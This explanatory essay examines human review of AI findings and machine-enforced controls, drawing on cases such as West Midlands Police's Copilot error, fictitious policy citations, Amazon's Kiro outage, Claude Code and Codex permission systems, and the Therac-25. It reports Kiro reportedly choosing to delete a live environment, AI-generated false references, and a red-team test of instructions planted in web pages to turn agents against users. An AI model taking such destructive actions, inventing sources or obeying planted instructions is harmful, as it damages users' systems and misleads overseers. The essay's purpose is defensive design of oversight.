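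The chair had also asked for information "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The request was sensible, but it left the police to judge whether their own evidence was robust. Asking for the Dutch reports, with the relevant passage marked beside each claim, would have made it harder for the police to respond with another confident paragraph. Anyone looking for the passage about the river would have found that the person in the water was a Maccabi fan.

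MPs then had trouble finding out where the invented match came from. On 1 December Guildford attributed it to "social media scraping", and on 6 January he told them that the force did not use AI and that a Google search had produced it. Another officer had also searched Google, which may have contributed to the confusion. Guildford wrote that he learned about Copilot on 9 January. The MPs accepted that he hadn't misled them intentionally, but found that others in the force already knew by the time he gave his second answer. The evidence suggested that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody had told him at first. If the intelligence manager's email had named the tool and its source, and officers had copied that note along with the claim, a reader in October could have seen where the claim came from.

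### What the police changed

Guildford retired in January. The acting chief constable, Scott Green, suspended Copilot across the force until it had guidelines, according to The JC. He also accepted the finding of confirmation bias and said the force should have consulted other cities and countries where Maccabi had played.

The inspectorate published its final report in September. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) describes a recommendation that chief constables put strong quality checks on intelligence work that uses AI. Under another recommendation, new guidance would tell members of advisory groups to declare any use of AI and have a person verify its output.

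A declaration would have helped here by showing everyone that the match came from a chatbot. But a rule that covers only AI material would have missed the figure of 5,000 officers, which came from a person. It would be safer to verify every claim that a decision depends on, whatever its source. Suspending Copilot also does not address the lost notes or the narrow range of people the force consulted.

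The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct, was still investigating when it published an update on 26 August. IOPC (2026) reported an indication that Guildford, a staff member and a senior officer may have committed gross misconduct, and said two other senior officers were under investigation for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. Guildford allegedly failed to ensure due diligence over the written report. The watchdog had not decided whether anyone had a case to answer, and it stressed that misconduct notices don't necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings.

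### A draft policy with invented references

South Africa's draft national policy on AI proposed a national AI commission, an ethics board and a regulator, among other bodies. Cabinet approved it for public comment on 25 March 2026, and the government published it on 10 April. On 27 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it because some of its sources did not exist.

The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy* reports that News24, a South African news outlet, checked the policy's bibliography and found that at least 6 of the 67 academic references were fictitious. These references cited nonexistent articles in real journals, and editors at three of the journals confirmed that they had never published them.

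IT-Online (2026) quotes Malatsi as saying, after an internal inquiry, that the most plausible explanation for the invented references was that drafters had included AI-generated citations without proper verification. It isn't certain that AI invented them, and he didn't name a tool or describe how anyone had used it. The headline's claim that AI wrote the policy goes further than his statement.

Civil servants drafted the document, subject experts took part in consultations, and the minister and then Cabinet reviewed it. Any of them could have stopped it, but they were probably judging the proposals rather than the bibliography. Cabinet ministers are expected to discuss whether a country needs an AI regulator, not to look up articles in the *South African Journal of Philosophy*. Each group could also reasonably assume that an earlier one had checked the sources. Four approvals provide no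 more protection against a false reference than one if nobody checks the references.

At ten minutes a reference, one person could have looked up all 67 in about 11 hours. Even a partial check would probably have found a false reference, which would have been a good reason to check the rest. If exactly six references were false, looking up ten at random would have given a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one, and looking up 20 would have given an 89 per cent chance.

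The damage was limited because the public comment period gave outsiders time to find the problem before the policy took effect, and the government acted within three weeks of publication. But the procedure did not require anyone to check the references, and News24 did so by choice. If it had written about the proposed regulator instead, the references might have remained in the final policy.

After the withdrawal, Malatsi promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance. The government planned to revise the draft and publish it for comment again. Punishing the drafters may make their successors more careful, but it doesn't determine who will check the references next time. The simplest remedy is to make one named person responsible for opening every source before the document goes to the minister.

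### References that supposedly made no difference

A similar failure occurred in Canada, where the province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid the consulting firm Deloitte nearly $1.6 million for a report on its health workforce. According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, a local news outlet, the Independent, found that the 526-page report cited papers that didn't exist and credited real researchers with work they hadn't done. The report listed Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, as an author of one of the nonexistent papers with six others, only three of whom she had worked with.

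Deloitte and the province could both have checked the references before the province released the report in May 2025. Errors in them became public in November. Deloitte said it had used AI selectively to support a small number of citations, not to write the report. It promised to correct the citations and stood by its recommendations, saying the corrections did not affect the findings.

That may be true, but it doesn't reflect well on the report. If a recommendation stays the same when its source turns out not to exist, either other evidence supported it or the source was never a reason for it. In the second case, the references only made the report look better supported than it was. Deloitte's claim is also hard to reconcile with the Independent's finding that the report drew on invented papers for conclusions about cost-effectiveness. Readers can't judge the claim without knowing what other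 evidence supported those conclusions.

Earlier in 2025, Deloitte made similar mistakes in a report for the Australian government, including an invented quotation from a court judgment. It gave a partial refund and likewise said the corrections did not affect its findings. A refund gives a firm some reason to check its sources, but the client has to discover the error first.

Other official bodies have also published reports with faulty citations. CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* lists threat reports by the European Union's cybersecurity agency and a White House report on children's health. By one count, 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of the EU agency's reports were incorrect. Dozens of footnotes in the White House report contained "oaicite", a marker that OpenAI's tools leave in citations. A text search would have found these markers. Software can also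 check whether an article exists, which would have caught the known false references in South Africa, but a person still has to read the article to find out whether it supports the claim.

These cases attracted attention because the documents were prominent, so they don't show how common invented references are. The Next Web cites a study in *Nature* that found at least one citation possibly invented by AI in 2.6 per cent of academic papers from 2025, compared with 0.3 per cent a year earlier. The increase is consistent with AI tools causing the problem. The figures concern academic papers, though, and government documents go through different checks.

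### An outage with two explanations

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud customers in one region temporarily lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking their spending. The interruption was minor, but the Financial Times and Amazon later gave different accounts of its cause.

TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* summarises the Financial Times's account, published in February 2026. Citing several anonymous Amazon sources, the newspaper reported that employees using the company's AI coding tools had triggered at least two outages. In one, according to a source, the Kiro agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the system it was working on and the set-up around it.

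Amazon replied the next day that AI was not the cause. It said that a user had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions that a person or program can use), and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It added that the interruption had affected one service in one of its 39 regions, that no customers had contacted it about the problem, and that the report of a second outage affecting its cloud business was entirely false. TechTarget noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

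Both explanations of the December interruption can be true. If Kiro did delete the environment, the outage required both an agent that chose to delete it and a role that allowed it to. Amazon had good reason to concentrate on access, because fixing the role would have prevented the outage whatever the agent decided. But its argument shows only that a person could have caused the same outage, not that a person would have been as likely to. An engineer with the same permissions might have tried a smaller repair first. One outage can't settle this, but Amazon could test it by comparing how often agents and engineers attempt destructive actions when they have the same access and similar problems to solve.

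It is also unclear who had a chance to stop the deletion, because Amazon did not say in its statement what the user saw beforehand or whether Kiro asked for approval. The user may have approved a clear plan to delete the environment, which would be a failure of judgement, or a vague plan, which would be a failure of explanation. If the user never saw a plan, there would have been no review gate.

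Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access to live systems without peer review, with or without AI. In a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool, 96 per cent did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent always checked it before committing it. Distrust alone evidently does not ensure that developers review the code, at least when they are free to skip it.

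After the interruption, Amazon introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for "production access", meaning access to the live systems that customers use. This could mean that a colleague approves an engineer's access once, or that a colleague approves each change. A colleague who approves access once may notice that a role is too broad, but an agent using that role can then do anything it permits. With approval of each change, someone other than the engineer running the agent could read and reject a plan to delete a live system.

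## What laws and professional rules ask of a human reviewer

Amazon chose to introduce peer review after its outage. The best-known laws on human review would probably not have required it, because they protect individuals from automated decisions about them, such as a refused loan. They also don't cover the extra servers at the booking site or the rule about temporary nurses. The EU's AI Act also covers advice that people act on, but only from systems with certain uses. Two older bodies of law come closer to requiring review of such changes. British public law requires officials to inform themselves properly before making any decision, including one about policy. US safety rules for chemical plants require a review before most equipment changes, whoever proposed them.

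### Decisions about one person

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing to assess someone's behaviour.

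Under 2017 guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities, a bank can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on every automated refusal, because human involvement must be meaningful rather than a token review. The EU's highest court went further in 2023, holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, which brings the agency that calculated the score under Article 22. A finding can therefore count as the decision when the person who receives it does little more than follow it.

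If an AI system attributes a dozen pump errors to one named nurse and the hospital suspends her without anyone looking at the cases, Article 22 would probably apply. It probably doesn't apply to a rule that keeps every temporary nurse away from the pumps, because no system has evaluated any of them individually, even though the rule takes work away from many more people.

Even where it applies, Article 22 doesn't always require human review before a decision takes effect. A company may let software decide alone if a contract makes this necessary, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person has a right to human intervention and can contest the decision. Review might therefore happen only after the decision, and only if the person asks for it.

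### The British test of meaningful involvement

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026, a change that Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, organisations may generally let software make significant decisions about people if they inform those people and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

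A decision counts as solely automated under the Act if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, though ministers can specify cases that do or don't qualify. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from Britain's data-protection regulator, lists five things a reviewer should do or have:

- assess the decision at a point where this can still affect the outcome
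- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. In one example that meets the criteria, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning.

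The engineer at the booking site would have done well on this test. They were trained, had the authority to refuse, and looked at the post before the change went live. An auditor could object that they ignored relevant data, but someone who believed the surge theory had no obvious reason to count customer requests. The criteria describe the conditions for a good review and don't measure whether the reviewer catches mistakes.

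The ICO's *Human review*, part of a toolkit for auditing AI systems, comes closer to measuring results. Reviewers should have appropriate knowledge, experience, authority and independence, as well as a manageable caseload. Independence includes being able to influence senior decisions, and job descriptions should set out the reporting lines. Organisations should also log every time a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reasons. The log won't show which wrong outputs reviewers accepted, and a short log could mean either that the AI is good or that reviewers aren't checking its outputs. An optional exercise that the toolkit calls mystery shopping could help distinguish these cases. Testers deliberately supply misleading information to find out whether the reviewer's input is meaningful. A company might similarly plant faulty proposals in its review queue.

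The criteria for meaningful involvement apply to decisions about people. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives AI meeting summaries as an example of what usually falls outside the rules, and the summary of the infusion-pump reports would probably fall outside them too. The guidance also isn't final. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

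Some public bodies face weaker tests. British police can make an automated decision without the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting public security, but a person must reconsider it as soon as reasonably practicable afterwards. A decision by the intelligence services isn't entirely automated if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence" it, and an opportunity that nobody uses would meet that wording.

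### Officials who rely on a summary

Older case law is a bigger legal risk for the director who signed the infusion-pump rule. Public decision-makers in England must take reasonable steps to inform themselves before deciding, a duty associated with a 1977 case about Tameside council and not limited to decisions about individuals. According to *AI in local decision making*, a guide by the law firm Browne Jacobson, an authority may struggle to defend its decision if it can't explain where its key inputs came from or how good they are. The director never asked how many pump set-ups temporary nurses perform, so a challenger would have an obvious argument that the director breached the duty.

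Public bodies must also avoid unlawfully limiting their own discretion. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, gives the example of an official who could choose among many outcomes but sets up a yes-or-no process that follows an algorithm's recommendations. The review form proposed earlier ends with a choice between approving and rejecting, so a public body that used it would need to add other options.

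These duties apply to a policy based on a bad finding, but a court considers them only if somebody brings a case, usually after the decision. Judges also tend to let the authority decide how much to inquire, unless its choice was unreasonable.

### A law that names automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as amended up to July 2026). The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The supplier must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision. Article 14 therefore applies even when a person makes the final decision, unlike the GDPR's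 Article 22, which doesn't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement.

Awareness of automation bias may not protect reviewers much, since faulty advice in the 2025 Pakistani trial lowered the scores even of physicians trained to evaluate a model's output. Article 14 doesn't require anybody to measure how many errors the overseers catch. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, found nothing in the law's drafting history to explain why automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions. They also argue that the causes of the bias don't match the way the Act divides responsibility between the supplier and the organisation using the system. A supplier can design a clear screen, for example, but can't control how quickly an employer expects reviewers to get through their cases.

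Article 14 has a stronger requirement for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The article doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer, and seeing it could make the second check much less useful. EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

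These duties don't apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The EU postponed both dates partly because technical standards were late. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

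Annex III doesn't list agents that diagnose faults on a hotel-booking site or general assistants that summarise reports for a policy team. It does list safety components used in running electricity, gas and water supplies, so a finding that changes a power network could fall under Article 14 if the finding came from such a component.

### What a chemical plant must do before a change

The US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, wrote its process-safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, after a 1984 release of methyl isocyanate killed more than 2,000 people in Bhopal, India. OSHA investigated American users of the chemical and found that its general standards didn't specifically cover the hazards of chemical processes (OSHA, 1992). The rule applies to sites with more than a set quantity of a dangerous substance, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine.

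In a hypothetical case, a steel valve on a dry chlorine line corrodes and nearly fails. An AI system reads the maintenance records, attributes the corrosion to the steel and recommends titanium, citing other plants where titanium valves have lasted for years. The citations are genuine, but those plants handle wet chlorine, which titanium resists well. Titanium can catch fire in dry chlorine. The eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the current text of the rule, sets out what the company would have to do.

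1. If the failure could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release, the company must start an investigation within 48 hours. The team needs at least one person who knows the process. Its report must describe the incident, the factors that contributed to it and any recommendations. The company must resolve those recommendations, document what it did, and review the report with the staff whose jobs it affects.
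2. The company then determines whether the new valve counts as a change. A valve that meets the existing design specification is a "replacement in kind" and skips the change procedure. If the specification calls for steel, a titanium valve does not.
3. Before making the change, the company must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, the time period for the change and the authorisation it needs.
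4. Affected operators and maintenance workers must learn about the change and receive training before the process restarts. The company must also update its safety information and procedures.
5. Construction materials are part of that safety information, so the new valve also triggers a review before start-up. Before chlorine enters the line, the company must confirm that the equipment matches the design, the procedures are adequate, the training is complete and the change procedure was followed.

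Writing the technical basis is the best chance to catch the mistake, because somebody has to explain why titanium suits this particular chlorine. The company is already required to have data on the chemical's corrosiveness and stability, which can be used to check the explanation. But an engineer in a hurry could paste in the AI's explanation. The rule lets the company decide who authorises a change and doesn't require that person to be independent of whoever proposed it.

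The booking site could adopt several parts of this procedure. In a plant, accepting the investigation's report doesn't approve the new valve, whereas the engineer accepted the surge theory and approved the extra servers with one click. With a time limit, those servers would have expired unless somebody renewed them. "Replacement in kind" is a simple form of risk tiering: restarting a crashed server with the same settings would skip review, while doubling the database would require it. The full procedure would be impractical for a thousand configuration changes a month.

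### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green (2021, revised 2022) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some emphasise that officials may overrule it, and some require meaningful human input. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green argues that the evidence suggests they can't. Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar point about automated control systems in 1983. She wrote that designers automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, then ask the person to check the machine.

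Green's second objection is that these policies make faulty tools look acceptable. An agency that would hesitate to let an unreliable algorithm decide alone may adopt it once an official has to sign each result. If the official can't catch the errors, the public gets a false sense of security, and the agency and its supplier can blame the official. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a similar problem in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared tax and welfare records and sent people debt notices between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but performance targets rewarded volume, and many notices went out without a proper review.

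Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show that empirical evidence supports the kind of human oversight it proposes. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the tool only after democratic approval. The health regulator, for example, might have to remove hazards from some test summaries and count how often its officials noticed the omissions. If they seldom did, it couldn't offer a director's signature as a safeguard.

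One reply is that human oversight often fails because organisations set it up badly. Sterz and colleagues, whose work the EDPS report draws on, say reviewers need four things: a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role. Poland's job centres fell well short of these conditions when they used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories. Advisers were formally allowed to override a category, but they had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

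Better management would probably have helped in Poland, but giving reviewers the conditions they need may not be enough. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment could see the image and were free to disagree, yet wrong suggestions still misled them.

Defenders of human review can also argue that it has purposes besides accuracy, since it gives the affected person someone to appeal to and makes someone answerable. Green's worry about blame weakens the point about answerability, because the person who signs is often a junior employee who had no say in buying the tool. The point about appeals is stronger, because the affected person can bring evidence that the first reviewer never had. A suspended nurse, for example, may know that she wasn't on shift that day.

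Green's proposal also misses tools that an institution never formally adopts. The use of Copilot at West Midlands Police was apparently unauthorised, so no adoption process would have kept out the football match it invented, and somebody still had to check the claim. Institutions can be persuaded too, as the city's safety advisory group was. These are good reasons to keep individual checks alongside institutional approval, but they don't answer Green's main demand that anyone who offers human review as a safeguard should have evidence that it works.

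### Whether the rules change outcomes

There is little direct evidence so far. Article 14's duties haven't started, and the new British provisions have applied only since February. The GDPR has at least forced some disclosure. In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied in an automated decision. If an organisation objects that this would reveal a trade secret, an authority or court must consider the claim. In May, according to Rijo, an Austrian court relied on that ruling to order a credit agency to disclose the required information within four weeks. Such disclosure helps people challenge their scores, but it doesn't show that scores have become more accurate.

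In a recent experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, as the EDPS describes it, 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI system and some without. One system was designed to reduce bias and another was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A legal right to overrule the system may therefore achieve little if reviewers think their employer would prefer them not to. The experiment tested human oversight, but not the effect of legally requiring it.

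The ICO (2026) reported evidence in a draft impact assessment in May that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes that keeping a person in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI. Regulators could get better evidence by making the ICO's mystery-shopping exercise compulsory for a sample of organisations and publishing how many of the planted errors the organisations' reviewers stopped.

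## Controls a machine enforces whatever the explanation says

A reviewer with training, authority and enough time can still approve a bad change because the explanation for it is convincing. A machine-enforced control removes that risk for a limited set of actions, because the software or hardware never receives the explanation.

### A convincing case for deleting a table

Suppose the booking company keeps a database table of old room rates that costs $400 a month to store. Once a year, the finance department reads the table through a spreadsheet to prepare a tax return. An AI agent recommends deleting the table because no current program references it, nobody has queried it in the past 90 days, and its newest row is two years old. All three statements are true, and an engineer who checked them would probably agree with the recommendation.

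At this company, neither the agent nor the engineer has permission to delete a table. Only a small deletion program does, and it takes the table's name but has no field for reasons. Before deleting a table, it checks that a separate system has restored a backup in the past week and that the restored copy matches the original. It also checks that a lock has kept everyone out of the table for 30 days. The data still exists during that time, so anyone whose work stops because of the lock can regain access within minutes.

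If something uses the table every T days, locking the table for W days has a W/T chance of revealing it, and is certain to once W reaches T. A 30-day lock will reveal any weekly job and nearly every monthly one, but has only an 8 per cent chance of including the day of the annual tax return. The company should keep the backup for more than a year to cover that case.

If the agent is right, the rule costs the company $400 for another month of storage and perhaps $20 a month for 13 months of backup, or $660 in total. If losing the tax records would cost $200,000, the rule is worth having when more than about one in 300 such deletions would be a mistake.

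The rule requires a restored backup because backups can fail without anybody noticing. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, described such a failure in *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017). An engineer trying to repair a database deleted the data on the wrong server. The regular backups had been failing, and the mail system had rejected the emails that reported the failures. GitLab recovered most of the data only because an engineer happened to have made a copy six hours earlier.

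### Fixed rules and classifiers

The deletion program applies a fixed rule, so the same facts always produce the same answer, and anyone who reads the rule can predict that answer. A classifier judges each action, so it can handle cases that nobody listed, but it can also misjudge them or be misled. A classifier checking whether the table was unused would have had the same evidence as the engineer, and would probably have reached the same conclusion as the agent too.

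In Claude Code, an administrator can write rules that deny an action, require the user's approval for it, or allow it without approval. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the approval rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first one that matches, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. Anthropic explains that the Claude Code software enforces these rules, not the model. Written instructions to Claude affect what it tries to do but not what the software permits.

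The product has several kinds of denial, and they differ in strength.

| Type of denial | What applies it | What can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission denial set by an administrator | Claude Code's software, before the classifier runs | A change to the administrator's settings |
| Hard denial | The classifier, from a rule in ordinary language | Nothing while auto mode is on |
| Soft denial | The classifier, from a rule in ordinary language | A listed exception, or a user's request for that exact action |

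The built-in hard denial forbids sending private data outside the organisation. A user's permission can't override this rule, but the classifier must still detect that a command would send data out. Anthropic therefore recommends the administrator's permission denial for actions that must never run.

Codex relies more on a sandbox, a boundary that the computer's operating system enforces. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, by default the agent can write only inside its workspace and has no network access. Within the workspace, it can read but not change the .git folder, which holds the project's version history, or the .codex and .agents folders, which hold configuration for agents. Teaching slides from UT Austin say sandbox limits "hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing".

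An agent that needs to cross the boundary must ask permission, normally from the user, who can choose to have a second AI agent review such requests instead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says this changes the reviewer and leaves the protected folders just as protected, but warns that the reviewing agent is "not a deterministic security guarantee". The reviewing agent reads the first agent's visible messages and tool output, both of which Anthropic hides from its classifier. This extra material may help the reviewer work out whose file is at stake, but it also exposes the reviewer to a persuasive explanation.

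Anthropic paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test how easily instructions planted in web pages and other material could turn an agent against its user. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each. In Codex, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19 per cent of the attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 6 per cent when the AI reviewer was on. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with the checks off, fewer than one in 1,000 succeeded against the latest Claude models, so auto mode's classifier had very few attacks to stop. The Codex figures are therefore better evidence of what an AI reviewer adds, although OpenAI has since released a new version.

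Fixed rules can also fail if the software doesn't apply them as documented. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide for its staff and students, warned that as of April 2026 Codex could read almost any file on a computer regardless of the user's settings, although OpenAI documented this access as configurable. OpenAI may have fixed the problem since. An administrator can check by creating a harmless file, forbidding the agent to read it and then asking for its contents, and should repeat the test after each update. Anthropic cautions that a rule that matches the wording of a command isn't a security boundary, and recommends its sandbox where a limit has to hold.

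### Tests, caps and staged release

Many software teams protect the main branch, the copy of the code they build their product from. Neither an engineer nor an agent can edit a protected branch directly. The system accepts a change only after the required tests pass, but mistakes the tests don't cover can still get through. At the booking site, the tests passed because the configuration change was valid. Tests also protect less if the agent can rewrite them in the same change, so the system should run the previous version of the tests as well.

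Restricted permissions and caps limit the damage from a mistake even if nobody notices it. A role with fewer permissions would have prevented Amazon's Cost Explorer outage. A cap might let an agent delete at most 100 rows at a time or, as in Meta's RADAR, merge at most a set number of changes a day.

In a staged release, a company first applies a change to a small share of its traffic and compares the results with those for the rest. If errors rise above a set level, software restores the previous version automatically. If a faulty change to the price service, which receives 600 requests a second, made 5 per cent of requests fail, a full release would cause 18,000 errors in ten minutes. A release to 1 per cent of traffic would cause 180, which the software would easily detect because about four would be normal.

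Smaller faults take more traffic to detect. If a change raises the error rate from 0.1 to 0.15 per cent, the 1 per cent stage will produce about five errors in ten minutes instead of four, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. At 10 per cent of traffic, there would be about 54 errors instead of 36, which would probably stand out.

Staged release reduces L in the cost condition. If it cut the average loss from $200,000 to $20,000 at the company with 1,000 proposals a month, the harmful proposals would cost $100,000 in total. The company spends $150,000 on review time, so even a perfect reviewer would cost more than the losses they prevented.

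Rollback works only when harm appears quickly in something the company measures and the company can undo it. It would not have caught the false surge theory at the booking site, because errors were falling at every stage as the cache refilled. It also can't restore a deleted table. Rolling back can even make matters worse. In 2012, a technician at the trading firm Knight Capital failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm. Old code on that server began sending unwanted orders. Staff then removed the new code from the other seven servers, which activated the old code there as well. The firm lost more than $460 million. It had no automatic limit to block orders once its total exposure passed a set amount. Such a limit would have worked even if nobody understood the fault.

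### Proofs that the recipient can check

These controls restrict what an agent can do, but they don't establish whether its finding is true. A proof checker can do that for claims that can be stated mathematically.

In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the computer scientist George Necula applied this idea to software from untrusted authors. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for instance that a program may read only the memory assigned to it. The author sends the program together with a proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient's computer then goes through the program and works out what would have to be true for it to be safe. If the program reads item i from a list of n items, numbered from 0, the condition is

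0 ≤ i < n

A short checking program confirms that every step of the author's proof is valid and that the proof establishes all the conditions. This check is mechanical, even if the proof was hard to find. The recipient derives the conditions from the program it receives, so the author can't substitute a proof of an easier claim. If somebody alters the program on the way, either the proof no longer fits and the recipient rejects the program, or the altered program is also safe.

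The recipient has to trust the policy and the checking software, but not the program's author. In earlier work, Necula and Peter Lee used the method for small programs that select network traffic, and the checks took only milliseconds. The proof shows only that a program follows the policy, so a program that discarded all the traffic could still satisfy a rule about memory.

People can accept a mathematical finding in the same way. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and it passed Lean, a program that checks proofs, as Sophie Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). The conjecture concerned polyhedra, which are flat-faced shapes in any number of dimensions. It held that the shortest path along the edges between any two corners of a polyhedron is never longer than a limit given by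 a single polynomial formula in the number of faces and dimensions. A mathematician can accept that the conjecture is false without being persuaded by OpenAI's account of the proof, or even reading it.

Somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians meant. A disproof must show that *for every* polynomial, some polyhedron needs a longer path than the polynomial allows. If the person who wrote the statement in Lean had put "for some polynomial" instead, the claim would be trivial. Opposite corners of a cube are three edges apart, so a cube already breaks a limit of two. Lean would accept a valid proof of either statement. The reviewer must also check the definitions of terms such as "polyhedron" and "path", and that the proof relies on no extra assumptions, which Lean can list. This is much less work than following the proof, but it needs someone who knows the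 subject.

Engineers can prove some facts about their own systems. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes et al., 2018) describes an Amazon tool that translates access rules into logic and determines, for example, whether they leave stored files open to the public. A company could use the same method to check that no agent's role permits it to delete a live system. Someone had to measure customer demand to establish that it rose at 02:10, because no proof could have shown that.

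### A radiation machine without its interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer. It could deliver a beam of electrons directly or use a far stronger beam to produce X-rays, which required a metal target between the beam and the patient. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical devices (hardware interlocks) that stopped the beam if the settings were unsafe. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

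Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive radiation overdoses, and at least three died as a result. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). In one Texas case, the operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it. The software registered only part of the correction, and the machine fired a beam of X-ray strength with no target in place. The patient should have received 180 rads (a unit of radiation dose), but later estimates put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000.

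The Therac-20 had the same software error as the Therac-25, but it also had hardware protection that the Therac-25 lacked. At the University of Chicago, students learning to use the Therac-20 sometimes entered settings in an odd order and blew its fuses. Nobody received an overdose, because the hardware cut off the beam.

Explanations did a lot of harm in the meantime. After an overdose in Ontario in 1985, AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the fault. They suspected a small switch, redesigned it and reported that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. The Texas overdoses happened after this repair and had a different cause. One operator testified that her training had left her thinking an overdose was virtually impossible. The machine stopped so often for minor faults that operators routinely pressed a key to proceed, much as Claude Code users approve prompts.

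A different software error caused the final overdose. A working interlock would have prevented overdoses from both errors, including the one nobody had found yet. This is a strong argument for limits that don't depend on a correct diagnosis. AECL eventually added hardware that could shut off the beam independently of the software.

### When a fixed rule does harm

A fixed rule can't recognise a good reason to break it. In an outage that costs the booking company $500 a minute, a rule that delays the right repair by 20 minutes costs $10,000. Let q be the share of blocked actions that would have been harmful, at $200,000 each. The rule is worth having if

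q × $200,000 > (1 − q) × $10,000

which means that q must exceed about 5 per cent. Only the actions that the rule blocks count here, whereas a review gate costs something on every proposal. A rule against deleting live databases easily meets this standard, since few such deletions are wise. A ban on all configuration changes during an outage probably doesn't, because it would mostly block repairs.

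Rules also cover only what someone thought to specify. Software can protect a named folder, but it can't restrict "old experiment files" to the user's own files unless someone specifies that. The deletion program makes a mistake easy to correct, but it doesn't assess whether the tax table is needed, so it would let the company delete the table after 30 days. Judging what the user meant requires a classifier or a person, and both make errors.

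Annoying rules also lead people to exempt themselves from all of them. Most of the Claude Code users who wrote rules to skip prompts for shell commands made them broad enough to let almost any command through. Auto mode ignores those broad rules. According to Anthropic, an administrator can go further with a settings file that turns off the mode without permission checks and makes Claude Code ignore users' own permission rules. This stops users from exempting themselves but leaves the annoying rule in place. If too many ordinary actions need review, OpenAI suggests first changing what the agent can do without review, for instance by giving it write access to one more folder it regularly needs.

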